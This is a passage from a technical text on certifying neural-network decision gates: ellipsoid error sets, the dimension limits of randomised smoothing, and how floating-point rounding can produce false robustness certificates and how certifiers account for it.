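When inputs have different error sizes, an ellipsoid is often a better choice than a ball or a box. It allows a different maximum error εi for each input but, like a ball, does not allow all of them to reach their maximum together. For an affine rule, the exact test becomes

w·x + √((ε1·w1)² + … + (εk·wk)²) ≤ b.

Delattre and colleagues compared the three shapes on a rule with six numbers. They adjusted each shape until it contained 95% of the injected faults, then used the exact test. Coverage was 45% with the ball, 48% with the box and 62% with the ellipsoid. With each shape, about 3.8% of approvals were unsafe because of faults outside the set. Fitting the set more closely to the faults raised coverage without a better algorithm or a weaker guarantee. Lipschitz and smoothing backends can also use an ellipsoid if the developer divides each input by its own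 εi and certifies a ball of radius 1.

### Smoothing in high dimensions

For smoothing with Gaussian noise, the factor √d is not just a result of careless conversion. The worst gate for a given vote is a half-space, and its boundary can face a corner of the box. The corner then lies r·√d away in exactly the direction that lowers the score fastest. A smoothing backend that knows only the vote share p therefore can't certify a tolerance above

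σ·Φ⁻¹(p)/√d.

The ℓ2 certificate from randomised smoothing implies an ℓ∞ radius of σΦ⁻¹(p)/√d for d inputs. With σ = 0.10 and p = 0.99, this radius is 0.116 for four inputs and 0.0023 for 10,000. The latter is about 0.6 of a step on the 8-bit scale.

*Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) points out that when the number of inputs, d, is large, the length of a Gaussian noise vector is almost always close to σ·√d. The noisy copies therefore lie in a thin shell around the original and hardly ever near it. With σ = 0.10 and 10,000 inputs, nearly every copy is about 10 away. The paper proposes noise distributions that put more weight near the centre, including one designed for box-shaped perturbation sets, and reports better certificates than earlier methods on standard image collections.

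Such designs can improve the results at a given size, but they can't remove the dependence on d. In 2020, Yang et al., Blum et al. and Kumar et al. published separate results on the limits of smoothing for box perturbations in high dimensions. A short argument gives a limit of this kind if we assume that the backend uses only the vote share and that the noise components are uncorrelated, with mean zero and standard deviation s.

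1. Let the true input differ from the observed one by r in every component. The sum of the inputs then rises by d·r.
2. The sum of the noise has a standard deviation of only s·√d, because uncorrelated errors partly cancel.
3. Consider a gate that allows a noisy copy when its sum is less than d·r/2 above the sum of the observed input. By Chebyshev's inequality, noise crosses this halfway point with probability at most q = 4s²/(d·r²).
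4. The gate's vote share is therefore at least 1 − q at the observed input and at most q at the true one. If q is small, the gate nearly always allows the observed input and nearly always refuses the true one.
5. A backend that sees only a vote share p can't exclude such a gate unless q is greater than 1 − p. It therefore needs s > (r/2)·√(d·(1 − p)).

For a vote share of 90% and a tolerance of r = 0.10, the noise must have a standard deviation above 0.03 with four inputs and above 1.58 with 10,000 inputs. The second value is larger than the range from black to white, so the noise would hide almost all of the image from the gate. The argument also applies to the distributions that Zhang and colleagues propose, because the symmetry of those distributions makes the noise components uncorrelated.

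The limit doesn't apply to a backend that uses more than the votes. A verifier can examine the weights and show that the gate is very different from the one in step 3.

#### Measurements and cameras

Most controllers that read physical quantities avoid much of this problem. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, so the factor is √5 ≈ 2.2, and a modest increase in σ can make up for it. Many gates can also drop the fields that the rule doesn't use, which reduces d.

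A controller that reads a camera image can't do this so easily, because the obstacle might appear in any part of the picture. For the street scenes in Massena and colleagues' experiment, a ball of radius 0.10 corresponds to a tolerance of about one seventieth of a step per value, while a slight change in the light alters most pixels by several steps. One option is to estimate a few quantities from the image, such as the distance to the obstacle, and certify only the controller that uses them. The certificate then doesn't cover the image-processing network and depends on a measured error for it.

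### Arithmetic with limited precision

The proofs in the previous sections use real numbers, but computers store most numbers in floating point, with a fixed number of digits. The common 32-bit format keeps about seven decimal digits, and each operation can introduce a relative error of up to 6 × 10⁻⁸. A network performs thousands or millions of these operations for each decision. Rounding can affect the certifier's calculations as well as the network's.

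Rounding error can make the exact affine test pass when it should fail. In 64-bit arithmetic, for example, 0.7 + 0.1 gives 0.7999999999999999, which wrongly passes a test for "less than 0.8". This is easy to prevent because the test needs only a few multiplications per constraint. A program can use exact fractions and round the norm upwards, or subtract a tiny allowance from the threshold.

#### False certificates from a proven certifier

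Lipschitz certificates usually have a lot of slack, which might be expected to absorb rounding errors. Murray tested this on a certifier that used exact fractions throughout and had a machine-checked proof of its code. The only remaining gap was that the networks ran in floating point.

For each of three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found certified inputs for which the classifier gave a different class to another input within the certified radius. With 32-bit arithmetic, these radii were between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter in practice. With 16-bit arithmetic, they were between 0.0004 and 0.009. Murray then searched around ordinary test images at the usual radii in 32-bit arithmetic and found no false certificates for these networks.

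The result changed when an adversary could choose the weights. Murray constructed networks that behave almost normally in real arithmetic but greatly magnify rounding errors. The altered digit classifier was still 98.3% accurate, and the certifier certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at the usual radius. At least 24 of those certificates were false. For the other two classifiers, at least 2.5% and 7.9% of the certificates were false. A developer who trains a gate in the ordinary way faces little risk from this, but someone who certifies a gate from an untrusted supplier can't rely on a proof in real arithmetic.

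#### Subtracting the rounding error

A larger Lipschitz constant would not solve the problem, because a rounded function has no finite Lipschitz constant. For example, rounding to whole numbers turns 0.499 into 0 and 0.501 into 1, so the output changes 500 times as much as the input. This ratio grows without limit as the two inputs approach 0.5 from opposite sides.

Murray instead keeps the constant for real arithmetic and bounds the rounding error separately. For a gate, let h be the exact score and ĥ the computed score. Suppose they differ by at most E1 at the observed input and by at most E2 anywhere in the ball.

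1. At any x′ in the ball, ĥ(x′) ≥ h(x′) − E2.
2. The Lipschitz bound gives h(x′) ≥ h(x) − L·ε.
3. At the observed input, h(x) ≥ ĥ(x) − E1.

Together these show that ĥ stays positive throughout the ball if

ĥ(x) > L·ε + E1 + E2.

The program computes E1 and E2 layer by layer. Each layer multiplies the incoming error by roughly the layer's norm, then adds a new error that grows with the number of inputs and the size of the values. The program also checks that no value in the ball can exceed the largest number the format can store.

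The bounds are often loose. Before deployment, a developer can tighten them by running the same network in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring how much the output changes. The table gives the share of test inputs that Murray's program certified.

| Task | Inputs | Real arithmetic | Rounding included | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Handwritten characters, 62 classes | 784 | 86.2% | 85.0% | 85.7% |
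| Particle-physics measurements | 28 | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| CIFAR-10, small colour images | 3,072 | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |

The colour images lose most, although their network has the same architecture as the one for the 62 character classes. The rounding bound grows with the norm of the whole input vector, which is 207 times ε for the colour images and 35 times ε for the characters. High-dimensional inputs are therefore a problem here too. For the physics task, the loss was 0.4 percentage points with layers of 128 units and 5.9 points with layers of 1,024 units, so a small controller should lose little.

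The program took 2 to 8 milliseconds per input on a laptop without the extra measurements. With 16-bit arithmetic, which some embedded processors use to save power, it could not certify any inputs. The guarantee also assumes standard rounding, and activation functions that add no rounding of their own, such as ReLU. Specialised chips and optimised software can calculate differently. Murray used a proof assistant to check the theory, but not the program that applies it.

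#### Verifiers have no slack to absorb it

Rounding is a more direct threat to complete verifiers, because they certify decisions with margins barely above ε. Murray reports that Jia and Rinard were the first to obtain false certificates from complete verifiers by exploiting rounding. Later researchers built networks with hidden behaviour that a complete verifier failed to detect. In some of these networks, that behaviour depended on the order in which the computer added numbers. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, nnenum and CORA among the tools that still assume real arithmetic, both for the network and for their own calculations. Rounding also produced the borderline counterexamples that caused problems at the 2025 verification competition.

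Some verifiers account for rounding, but doing so can greatly reduce the number of certificates they issue. Murray tested GPUPoly, which uses linear bounds without splitting, in a setting that deliberately undercounted its rounding errors. GPUPoly kept 99.6% of the correct certificates it had issued in real arithmetic for the digits, but only between 1.3% and 70% for four other image tasks. Murray's Lipschitz method kept at least 98% on four of the five tasks and 77% on the colour images. The results differ because GPUPoly adds a rounding term to every product and these terms build up through the network, whereas the Lipschitz method adds one term at the end.

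#### Rounding the noise

Rounding inside the gate does not affect randomised smoothing. Its theorem holds for any function, including the one the computer calculates with rounding errors, as long as the same noisy input always has the same chance of approval.

The weak point is the theorem's assumption that the noise follows a continuous Gaussian distribution. Under that assumption, two nearby inputs can produce the same noisy copies with slightly different probabilities. In floating point, the computer can produce only a finite number of copies, and rounding can make some of them possible for one input but not the other. A gate could then allow copies that come only from one input and refuse those that come only from the other, however close the inputs are, so the proof's comparison of probabilities no longer works.

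Voráček and Hein (2023) developed a form of smoothing that remains sound in floating point. The smoothing theorem suggests how this is possible, because it covers every gate, including one that first rounds each noisy input to a fixed grid. If the program draws grid points with exactly the probabilities that Gaussian noise would give them, the original proof applies without a correction term. The grid must be the same for every input, and the certificate also assumes that the random numbers are good enough.
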